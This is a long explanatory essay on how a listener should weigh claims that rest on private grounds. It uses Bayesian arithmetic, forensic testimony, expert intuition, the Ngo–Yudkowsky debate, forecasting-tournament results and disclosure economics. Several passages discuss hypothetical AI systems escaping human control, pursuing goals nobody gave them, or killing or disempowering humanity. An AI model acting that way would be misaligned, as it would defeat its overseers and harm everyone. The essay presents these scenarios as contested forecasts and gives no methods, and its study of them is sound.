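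Suppose that all five saw the same test. Even if they have not conferred, their reports are no longer independent evidence about the claim, because they all depend on what that test showed. If the test gave good grounds, the probability that all five report them is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. If it did not, and each errs separately, the probability is one in 100,000. The five reports make it practically certain that the grounds exist, so the listener reaches 52.6 per cent, as he would if he had seen the test himself. One report takes him to 29 per cent, two to 47 and three to 52, so later reports add little.

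Lawyers meet the same problem when several witnesses describe one event. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, separate testimony that an event happened from the event itself, and treat the inference from one to the other as its own stage of reasoning. If the first witness is perfectly credible, a second witness to the same event usually adds nothing. A second witness is useful when the first might have been wrong, which is why the second researcher in the example still adds 18 points. Schum and Martin also found that people who had to combine a large amount of evidence in their heads counted redundant testimony twice and treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. The same people did not make these errors when they judged the logical details of the evidence one at a time.

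Even 52.6 per cent is too high if the five share a mistake. If one of them misread the test and the others took her word for it, five reports are worth no more than one, and the listener should stop at 29 per cent. Something similar can happen across a field when experts become confident because their colleagues are.

The listener can also calculate how much a retelling weakens a report. Suppose the researcher speaks only to an adviser, who passes her report on to the listener. He relays 80 per cent of her real reports, and in 10 per cent of the cases where she made no report, he says she did. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.7 to 2.3, and the listener's probability comes to about 21 per cent.

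### "Someone inside says so"

Often a listener does not choose whom to ask, but hears that somebody inside a company has alarming reasons she cannot disclose. Suppose 50 insiders might have said this, each with a false-report rate of only 2 per cent. If he had picked one of them in advance, asked her, and heard that she had private grounds, he should raise his credence from 10 to 45 per cent.

The calculation changes if the listener hears only from whoever comes forward. When there is nothing to report, the probability that all 50 insiders keep quiet is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one speaks anyway. Even if somebody is certain to speak when good grounds exist, the likelihood ratio of "someone inside says so" is only about 1.6, which moves the listener from 10 to about 15 per cent. With 500 such insiders, he would almost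 certainly hear a false report, so hearing that somebody had spoken would tell him almost nothing.

He learns much more if he finds out how many spoke and what each of them could have seen. Fifty insiders with this false-report rate will produce one report on average when there are no good grounds. If all 50 had seen good grounds and felt free to say so, about 40 would have reported them. A single report from 50 people with the same access and the same freedom to speak is therefore a reason to doubt that the grounds are any good. But if he can establish that the speaker is the only one who saw the relevant test, the others' silence doesn't matter, and he can go back to 45 per cent.

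### Silence

If hearing a report should raise a listener's probability, not hearing one should lower it. With f at 0.1, the researcher stays silent 48 per cent of the time if the claim is true and about 86 per cent of the time if it is false. If the listener asks whether she has private grounds and she mentions none, he should go from 10 to about 6 per cent. Before he asks, there is about an 18 per cent chance that she will report private grounds, which would raise his probability to 29 per cent, and an 82 per cent chance that she won't. Weighted by their chances, the two results average out at the 10 per cent he started with. If they didn't, he could predict which way the conversation would move his probability on average, and he should already have moved it.

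The researcher's silence is like a negative result on a medical test, but it is much weaker evidence. In D'Agostini's made-up example, an HIV test detects 99.9 per cent of infections and clears 99.8 per cent of healthy people, so a negative result divides the odds of infection by about 1,000. The researcher's silence reduces the listener's odds that the claim is true by less than half, because she might lack good grounds even if the claim is true, or have them and keep quiet.

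How much the researcher's silence means depends on how readily she speaks. Suppose a more reticent colleague would report good grounds only 8 per cent of the time when she has them, and 1 per cent of the time when she does not. Her lie factor is the same, 0.125, so her report would also take the listener to 29 per cent. Her reticence does not make her reports more credible, because it reduces true and false reports in the same proportion. But it makes her silence nearly worthless as evidence, lowering the listener's probability only from 10 to 9.7 per cent. The same is true of the silence of anyone whose contract forbids them even to mention that they have seen something.

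The silence of a large group can be stronger evidence. If 50 insiders had all seen the relevant tests and were as willing to speak as the researcher, but none reported anything, the listener could be practically sure that the tests had not provided good grounds for the claim. He should then lower his confidence in the claim to 4.5 per cent, but no lower, because it might be true even though the tests showed nothing.

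### Borrowing the speaker's likelihood ratio

When a forecaster says that her private grounds multiply the odds by six, a listener may be tempted to multiply his own odds by six. Forensic statisticians have argued about this step because expert witnesses often state their findings in the same form. A handwriting expert may testify that her findings are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant wrote a letter than if a stranger did, and a juror may then multiply his own odds by 1,000.

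Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, object that a juror who multiplies his prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio is not applying Bayes' rule, although people often present the calculation that way. The rule gives a person's posterior odds from that person's own prior odds and likelihood ratio. To the juror, the expert's statement is new information, and he has to ask how likely she was to make it if the defendant wrote the letter and how likely if the defendant did not. Lund and Iyer add that a juror who adopts an expert's ratio has no way to proceed when two experts give different ratios for the same evidence.

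The same report can deserve very different weight depending on what the listener knows about the reporter's accuracy. Suppose an expert examines glass fragments from a suspect's clothing and reports that they are "identified" as coming from a broken window. The juror has no data on how often she is right. He assumes only that she is more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false, and treats every pair of values for those two probabilities that fits this assumption as equally plausible. His likelihood ratio for her statement should then be 2. If he learns of tests in which she said "identified" in 95 per cent of the true cases and 5 per cent of the false ones, his ratio should approach 19 as the number of tests grows. If he had first put the probability that the fragments came from the window at 10 per cent, her report would raise it to 18 per cent without the tests and towards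 68 per cent with a great many of them.

In one reply, Gittelson and colleagues agreed that decision makers must use their own likelihood ratios, but said that nobody had argued otherwise. Lund and Iyer answer with passages from the forensic literature that assign the ratio to the expert and never mention the listener's. Two of these passages come from an article co-written by eight people who signed the reply. Other forensic statisticians defend the practice openly. Aitken and Nordgaard call it an excellent method of passing information from an expert to a decision maker. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) works out a formal version, in which one person asks another to assess some evidence and uses the answer in place of his own likelihood ratio.

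A listener who borrows the speaker's ratio in effect sets f to zero and accepts her reading of the evidence. That may do little harm if he knows that errors are very rare compared with the ratio she claims. It does more harm when her grounds are private, because nobody else can repeat the test or question her about her reasoning. In the example, if a researcher truthfully reports a likelihood ratio of 10 for her grounds, a listener who borrows it would move to 52.6 per cent, when he should move only to 29 per cent.

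### What the listener has to guess

The calculation is only as accurate as the listener's inputs, which for private grounds are mostly guesses. He cannot know a and b because he has not seen the grounds and can only judge what usually convinces someone like her. If he thinks she would come across equally persuasive grounds 20 per cent of the time when the claim is false (b = 0.2), even seeing them would make him only 25 per cent confident in the claim, and her report makes him 19 per cent confident. He can estimate f from her record and motives, but he may have few earlier cases to go on.

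A listener can also treat the error rate f as unknown. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) does this for testimony about rare events, starting from the assumption that testimony is in general more than 80 per cent reliable. That assumption matters less as the number of testimonies grows. When a listener has only one report, his conclusion depends heavily on his starting assumption about f.

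Uncertainty about f should also make him more cautious than he might expect. Suppose he thinks the researcher is equally likely to be careful, with f at 0.01, or careless, with f at 0.4. The report would take him to 48 per cent if he knew she was careful and to 14 per cent if he knew she was careless. Since he doesn't know, it should take him to 21 per cent, which is lower than the midpoint of 31. Careless people make many more such reports, so her report raises the probability that she is careless from 50 to 82 per cent.

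D'Agostini recommends varying an uncertain number over a wide but believable range to see how much the answer changes. If the listener thinks f is between 0.05 and 0.2, his new probability should be between 21 and 37 per cent. Although that range is wide, he can still conclude that her report deserves real weight and that he should not respond as if he had seen the grounds himself. If he cannot rule out anything between 0.01 and 0.8, the answer could be anywhere between 10 and 48 per cent, and he would do better to find out more about the speaker than to refine the arithmetic.

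The formula also makes simplifications that better guesses would not fix. It treats good grounds as either present or absent, but real grounds vary in strength, and people are more likely to mention the stronger ones. It assumes the probability of a false report is the same whether the claim is true or false, which may be wrong when people turn to private grounds because their public case has failed. And the listener has heard from only one side, while someone else may have private grounds against the claim but no occasion to mention them.

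## When judgement that cannot be explained deserves trust

The most direct way to estimate a speaker's false-report rate is to count her past mistakes, and for some experts this is easy. Van Inwagen's chicken sexers separate day-old male chicks from females that look almost the same. A sexer opens the chick's vent and looks inside for less than half a second. The best sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. If a chick is equally likely to be male or female and such a sexer says "female", the buyer can be 98 per cent sure she is right without knowing what she saw. Within weeks the males grow combs, so the buyer can count her errors.

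Like van Inwagen, Robert Brandom says in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998) that chicken sexers can't explain their skill. In the version he repeats, they believe they use their eyes but really go by smell. Richard Horsey, in *The Art of Chicken Sexing* (2002), objects that this is a legend, because sexers know they are looking at a small bump inside the vent, and teachers describe it to trainees.

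Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how much such a description helps in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987). People with no experience correctly sexed 60.5 per cent of 18 photographs of chicks' vents, which included some rare and difficult ones. The researchers then told them where to find the bump and that it is usually rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. The same people then got 84 per cent right, about as good as a group of professionals on the same pictures. Professionals still need long practice to work quickly on live birds, but careful questioning of an expert had put a large part of a famously inexpressible skill into a few sentences. When an AI researcher says she cannot explain a hunch, it may be worth having a skilled interviewer question her about it.

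The legend would be harmless even if it were true. The buyer trusts the chick sexer because he can check her verdicts, so it wouldn't matter to him if she were wrong about how she reached them.

### Kahneman and Klein's conditions

Most expert judgments are harder to check. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. They worked together for several years to find out when each of them was right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if her environment is regular enough for some cues to predict outcomes, and if she has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues.

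One of the fire commanders Klein studied ordered his crew out of a burning house without knowing why, just before the floor collapsed. He later worked out that the room had been too hot and the fire too quiet, because it was burning in the basement below. Fires behave in regular ways, and he had fought many of them. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched candidates for officer training solve a problem in groups and felt sure he could see who would lead well. Reports from the officer school kept showing that his forecasts were little better than guesses, yet he felt just as sure about the next group. He and Klein therefore warn against treating an expert's confidence as a sign that she is right.

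A regular environment can still be full of chance. Poker is regular enough for players to become skilled at it, although they often lose with good hands. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein consider the future prices of individual shares and distant political events practically unpredictable, so anyone with a good record of predicting them has probably been lucky. They add that a person can be highly skilled at some parts of her job and have no skill at others, and she may not notice when a task is outside her skill.

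AI research has parts of both kinds. An engineer who has trained hundreds of models and feels that a training run is about to go wrong will often know within a day whether she was right, so her hunch deserves a good deal of trust even if she can't explain it. A forecast that AI will kill or disempower humanity currently meets neither condition. Nobody has watched a series of systems more capable than people and seen which ones escaped control, so nobody has been able to learn the warning signs from experience. If the forecast is right, the decisive feedback will come once and too late to be useful, and if it is wrong, the forecaster may not find out for decades, because she can always say that the catastrophe has not happened yet.

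It is less clear whether the environment is regular. There may be firm regularities in how very capable minds behave, and some pessimists think they know what these are. But people usually discover such regularities through practice, and those who feel sure that there is nothing to fear have had no more practice than the pessimists. Unexplained confidence on either side deserves little weight unless something else can take the place of feedback, such as having learned the relevant pattern from other problems or having predicted things that have since happened.

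### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a claim of the former sort, and Richard Ngo asked him for evidence of the latter. That September they began a series of written conversations about how hard it will be to keep highly capable AI under control. Ngo thought people might build systems that were very good at science but had little tendency to pursue goals in the world, and then use them to work out how to control stronger ones. Yudkowsky thought this hope came from not knowing what doing science and pursuing goals have in common. He thought that solving hard problems requires deep patterns of reasoning about how to reach an outcome, and that a system that learns them for science is close to being able to use them for anything else. He compared it to a system that drives red cars well, which would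 almost certainly be able to drive blue ones too, even if nobody had trained it on them.

Ngo suggested that they look at what science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't had much luck explaining this to anyone, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer". Instead, he argued that people who don't know what two abilities share will predictably think them easier to separate than they are, so Ngo should move towards Yudkowsky's view without waiting for the details. Ngo said that he saw the opposite bias too, since people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this also happens. He said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any mind must both see and hear. If ignorance can bias people in both directions, Ngo can't work out which way to move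 just from knowing that he lacks the details.

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to this in a later conversation. Yudkowsky said that learning specifics about how AI will use computation would move people away from estimates based on the human brain. He was unwilling to supply those specifics, saying that stating a true theory of how to build highly capable AI does the world a disservice, while an argument based on a false theory is unsound. Ngo answered that on a related question, learning specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because humans had, but the more he learned about human evolution, the more he attributed the human leap to a sharp growth of culture, which he did not expect to recur in AI.

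Yudkowsky also said that Ngo would need practice to see what Yudkowsky saw. When they discussed expected utility, the theory that a consistent agent weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely the outcome is, Yudkowsky proposed homework. Ngo could take a few dozen agents whose choices seemed to violate the theory and work out how to "pump money" from each, for instance by selling it a series of trades that leaves it where it started but poorer. Yudkowsky thought that most people in Ngo's circle had never found a simple generalization that keeps working in cases where it doesn't obviously apply, and he said that much of his own knowledge came from using such generalizations.

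Homework like this provides feedback, because the student either finds the trades that take the money or fails to. It could make someone very good at spotting inconsistent choices. But it gives no practice at predicting what a neural network will learn from training, which is what the two men disagreed about.

Ngo repeatedly asked for successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky said there were few, because most of what a deep theory predicts is already familiar. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, and a sceptic will reply that this is common sense. Expected utility predicts that people want some things more than others, and that if regulation blocks one way of making money, they will look for another. Ngo replied that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that predicting in advance is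 nearly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said there are only two major data points on general intelligence, natural selection and humans, so anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some unstated theory instead. Ngo thought that having so few data points made the lack of successful predictions more serious.

They then argued about which theories count. Ngo agreed that probability is a deep theory and said it had made novel predictions, such as most applications of the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, which seemed to him too easy. In written comments included in the log of a later discussion with Rohin Shah, he added that Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but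 probability theory is a different kind of idea and shouldn't be expected to lead to a planet. He also wrote that nobody would have asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful before letting him use it on planetary orbits. Yudkowsky thought the right question was how we know that the thing in the world comes close to the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined. When Yudkowsky called something a prediction of his theory, Ngo said, he was in much the same position as when the investor George Soros says that something follows from his theory of "reflexivity". Ngo thought a full explanation would be the best remedy, but he had asked for advance predictions because the explanation was so hard to give.

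Yudkowsky is right that mathematics earns trust differently from physics, but this supports his case less than it seems to. Probability theory earned trust because anyone with the training can follow the proofs, while he had said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge felt doomed. A gambler also can't learn from proofs whether the dice in front of him are fair. The claim that matters for catastrophe, that AI systems trained by something like present methods will end up close to the theory's ideal agent, is empirical in the same way. Yudkowsky's everyday examples don't support it against Ngo, who never doubted that humans have desires and make plans. Observations that both men expected have a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many there are.

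Yudkowsky had a better point about double standards. Ngo had asked for his objections to an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which argues that AI will transform the economy gradually. Yudkowsky said that much of the essay explains why its theories should not be expected to fit even the record of human evolution, and he wondered whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions of those theories. If missing predictions count against pessimists, they count equally against gradualists, and a theory can be true without having made any successful predictions. But a listener then has neither an explanation nor a record to check, and must rely on his opinion of Yudkowsky's general ability. Ngo was in that position, and said at the end of the conversation that he hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to move toward Yudkowsky's view after more thought, but probably not most of the way.

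### How the forecasters have done

Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human level. Yudkowsky said nothing particular came to mind, and that his view of the future did not usually produce such predictions. He credited Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

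Yudkowsky has been frank about one failure. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players years earlier than most people had expected. Yudkowsky later admitted that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains", as quoted in a reply to Riceissa's 2019 LessWrong question about rumors that insiders expected advanced AI soon. He explained that reality had turned out to be more extreme than his position in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his position that AI was likely at some point to become far more capable within weeks or hours. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought AI would need separate training in many fields.

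AlphaGo and GPT-3 were evidence against Hanson, but how they were built was also evidence against Yudkowsky. He had expected fast gains to come from an AI improving itself, but they came from training larger networks on more computers. He told Ngo that he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to advance quickly and overlooked a boring one that came first. He maintains that the argument about self-improvement still holds for sufficiently capable systems. Still, he was closer than Hanson about the speed of progress but wrong about its source, and his argument for catastrophe depends much more on knowing how capable systems will work than on knowing how soon they will arrive.

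He also made a few guesses in the 2021 conversations. He said he would not be surprised to see online anime companions holding impressively humanlike conversations, and companies now sell them. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized, but two months later he withdrew the word "expect" as incautious. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although ordinary buyers still can't get a car that drives itself everywhere.

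Other well-known figures have also made wrong forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns of extinction, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still short of radiologists. Yann LeCun, who dismisses the warnings, said in a 2022 interview that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. But a few anecdotes can't show which side forecasts better, because the errors people remember are the famous ones.

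A tournament gives a fairer comparison. In 2022, 169 people forecast a range of risks to humanity and many shorter-term developments. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events of many kinds. Of the 172 questions, 38 have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Four of the resolved questions concerned AI directly. Three were about standard tests of language models, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

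| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four ratios together would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came about because language models improved faster than people expected, so it is safer to count them as one surprise, or perhaps two, which favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 12 to 1.

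Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Educated members of the public did far worse than either. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing will change and that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules tend to do well.

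Forecasts over a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the best AI scores at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the forecast was 60 and the result 72.6. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI describes most of the forecasts as close, but it wrote that before a correction raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 and doubled the miss. These forecasters also had an easier task than the tournament's, because they looked one year ahead instead of three and some of the progress had already happened. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent.

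### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities shows that someone understands how fast AI is improving. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and success in predicting benchmark results is little evidence of good judgement about either. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will outperform human experts by 2050, and a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, his total is 2 per cent. A forecaster with an excellent record on capabilities puts the same chances at 90 and 50 per cent, for a total of 45 per cent. If her record persuades him to adopt her first figure, his total rises to 3.6 per cent. Even if he were certain that such AI would arrive, it would be only 4 per cent. Almost all of their disagreement is about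 what happens afterwards, and she has no record on that.

He might give her some credit there as well, since people who forecast carefully in one area may be careful in others. The institute has used the tournament to test this, comparing participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. So far the correlations are all close to zero. The median superforecaster had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median expert at 3, so a strong correlation would have given listeners some reason to prefer one figure. Its absence is weak evidence, because only four of the questions were directly about AI progress and the participants did not differ much in accuracy. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters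 gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9.

Near-term forecasting questions would be more useful if they concerned the step on which people disagree. For example, forecasters could predict whether systems trained only to answer questions will start pursuing goals nobody gave them, or whether a method for controlling one model will still work on its more capable successor. The outcomes would bear directly on Ngo's hope that a system could be very good at science and have little inclination to act on its own. Progress in mathematics doesn't settle whether that hope is justified, because Yudkowsky granted that a machine might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous in this way.

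Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a test on which they would make opposite predictions. Ngo suggested comparing GPT-3 with people of well below average ability who had spent a month on an economics textbook. Yudkowsky objected that the people should study what the model had trained on, such as a thousand online arguments about inflation. Ngo then asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said it could do this by repeating arguments it had read, without being able to do science. Well-reviewed papers written by an AI would not have settled the matter either, because he did not trust the reviewers. Ngo thought this position was reasonable enough but made it harder to find an experiment on which they disagreed. Until somebody finds one, a listener can't use their track records to decide between them on this point, however many of their other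 predictions are tested.

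## Motives for withholding reasons

Most speakers have no record of predictions for a listener to check, but the listener can still ask what they gain by withholding their reasons. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked this in "The AI Timelines Scam", the 2019 post that started the LessWrong debate about secret reasons for short timelines. An AI organization she did not name had been saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, would probably arrive within 20 years. It said it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help others build AGI sooner. When Taylor mentioned this to a colleague, he called it a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it.

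### Taylor's argument and the replies

Taylor thought her colleague had immediately picked the most likely explanation. Founders who promise a lot usually raise more money than those who promise little. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won European funding, which Taylor put at 1.3 billion euros, but nobody has simulated a human brain.

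Fear of a rival also brings in money. In the late 1950s the US Air Force argued for building more nuclear missiles by claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead, when it was in fact far behind. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 flights that gave him good reason to doubt this "missile gap", but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. The public therefore heard the Air Force's private grounds for the claim but not his grounds for doubting it. Taylor saw the same pattern in AI. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the Defense Department responded with large programs. When the Japanese project wound down in 1992, having missed many of its goals, some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get more government money.

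Taylor claimed less than her title suggests. She did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and blamed motivated reasoning they didn't notice in themselves. She accepted that some researchers might have private information showing that AGI was near, though she thought it unlikely, and she did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away. It makes little difference to a listener whether a speaker is lying or self-deceived, because the false-report rate includes both. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the organization's forecast looks better now than it did in 2019. This is only weak evidence that its secret reasons were good, because the forecasts of people who merely guessed that AGI was near look better now too.

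A participant who worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but wrote in his own name, replied that secrecy about dangerous technology can be right. He thought it had been sensible not to discuss openly whether nuclear weapons were possible. He also suggested that outsiders mistake urgency for confidence. Someone who thinks he has a 5 per cent chance of Lyme disease may sensibly act at once, because treatment works best early. A researcher may spend nearly all her time preparing for AGI within ten years even if she thinks it will probably take longer.

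The participant who invented Alice, the researcher with a secret too dangerous to explain, worried that if listeners treat every secret reason as a bluff, an honest Alice must either publish something harmful or lose her reputation. She may also avoid research whose results she could not talk about, and few people were working on AI safety to begin with. Taylor, the opponent who found Alice's excuse too convenient, replied that if Alice will neither argue in general terms nor let a trusted third person see the material, she could be right but is very unlikely to be, and she loses reputation for that reason.

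Both of them have a point, because Taylor's policy combines two responses that can be separated. He can decline to change his view much on Alice's word without accusing her of anything, and she then loses only influence she has given him no reason to grant. Publicly calling her a fraud harms her much more and would deter the honest researchers she represents.

Another participant pointed out that the harm of publishing depends on whether the reasons are right, since a mistaken argument about how to build AGI will not help anyone build it. If Alice gives her idea a one in five chance of being correct, the expected harm is about a fifth of what it would be if she were certain. The defender of secrecy mostly agreed. So Alice can justify her silence most easily when she is very confident, but listeners have reason to doubt confidence that no outsider has had a chance to criticize. Low confidence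 doesn't always justify publishing, because a fifth of an enormous harm may still be enormous, and a wrong idea can prompt somebody to try a useful experiment. But secrecy also does harm, because safety researchers waste time reconstructing one another's arguments and other AI researchers lose respect for a field that will not explain itself.

One critic rejected Taylor's whole method. He said that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines, or about the biases of either American political party, and that evidence people could find whether or not a belief is true should not change anyone's mind. Taylor replied that she could not honestly have written an equally strong essay for the other side, and that courts do not dismiss a case just because a lawyer can always argue something. Her reply is fair, but it does not show how large the bias is. The critic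 suggested measuring it by asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Their answers would help listeners estimate how often people claim private grounds they lack, and how often they conceal grounds they have.

### When cheap talk is informative

A claim to have secret reasons is usually cheap talk, since the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it, but it can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a well-informed speaker who sends a message to a listener, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the speaker can convey more when their interests are closer.

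Suppose an adviser knows how risky a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a minister considers every value equally likely. The minister wants the level of precautions to match the risk, and the adviser wants it to be 10 points higher than the risk. Each is less happy the further the precautions are from their preferred level.

The adviser cannot usefully report an exact figure. If the minister took her figures at face value, she would add 10 to each. If he subtracted 10, she would add 20. But she can credibly tell him whether the risk is "low", meaning below 30, or "high". When he hears "low", he sets precautions at 15, the middle of that range, and when he hears "high", he sets them at 65. If the risk is 20, she would like precautions at 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she says "low". If the risk is 50, she would like 60, so she says "high". She has no reason to lie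 in either case, but the minister learns only which range the risk is in, even though she knows the exact number.

If she wanted precautions only 2 points higher than he does, she could credibly use five grades. If she wanted them 25 or more points higher, she could not credibly tell him anything, and he should choose 50 whatever she said. The lost detail hurts the adviser too. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that before the adviser learns the facts, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most grades.

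Whether a speaker is selfish matters less to a listener than whether she wants him to do what he would choose to do if he knew what she knows. Nearly everyone, including the head of an AI company, would rather not die in a catastrophe. Interests diverge more over who should get research money and whom governments should regulate. The same researcher may therefore be quite credible when she says a system is dangerous and less credible when she says her institute needs a larger budget to study it. In the example, the minister knows how far the adviser's wishes differ from his own. In the dispute about AI, people disagree about how far speakers' wishes differ from their listeners', and a listener who underestimates the difference will give too much weight to what he hears.

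### When silence is bad news

In the cheap-talk case the speaker can say anything. Economists also study speakers who can prove what they know and can withhold information but not lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what a listener should infer when such a speaker keeps quiet. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheap to own over its lifetime. The customer can believe the chart and still wonder about the charts he has not seen.

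Suppose ten AI companies have each earned a different grade from 1 to 10 on safety tests. Each can publish its grade for free, and nobody can fake one.

1. If outsiders assume that a silent company is average, with a grade of 5.5, the companies with 6 or more will publish.
2. Outsiders then know that the silent companies have grades from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 will publish.
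3. The remaining grades average 2, so the company with 3 will publish, and then the company with 2 will do the same.

Only the worst company gains nothing by publishing, so outsiders should assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

Silence shows that a speaker's reasons are poor only if she could share them without difficulty or penalty. Suppose there are two companies at each grade from 1 to 10, and a contract forbids one of each pair to publish its grade. If outsiders cannot tell which companies have contracts, companies with grades 1 to 4 and no contract do best to stay silent. The silent companies then have an average grade of 4.6, not far below the overall average of 5.5. If outsiders can find out who has a contract, they can infer that any silent company without one has a grade of 1, but they learn nothing about the grades of the others that are silent. A listener may therefore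 learn more by checking the obstacle a speaker claims than by speculating about her character.

Until May 2024, outsiders could not easily check whether an agreement was keeping former OpenAI employees silent. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog a report by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them for life from criticizing the company and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Former employees' silence in those years was therefore weak evidence that the company was safe. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also promised to drop the clause against criticism from its standard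 paperwork and to release people who had already signed, unless the promise not to criticize was mutual. Their silence has since become somewhat more informative, although they still owe the company confidentiality.

Some people withhold their reasons because publishing them would be dangerous. A contract silences people whether their reasons are good or bad, but this motive is strongest when the reasons are correct, because publishing them then does the most harm. A listener should therefore not count a speaker's silence about the details against her, though he can still expect a general account. People also have more ordinary motives for silence. One participant in the 2019 debate imagined a student who hopes to advise governments and fears that opinions he voices now will count against him later. He can't safely say "I want to hide my views on this" either, because that would tell people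 he has something to hide.

Even evidence that people can check may mislead if speaker and listener misjudge each other. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) imagine a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. who has a surveillance video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9.20. He could have reached the shop by speeding, so the video is only modest evidence of innocence, and the jury also has to consider what sort of defendant would show it. An innocent defendant might withhold it for fear that jurors will take it as a sign of guilt, while a guilty one might show it because he expects it to help him. In that case, jurors who believe that only innocent defendants show such videos will become more confident of his innocence when they should become less confident.

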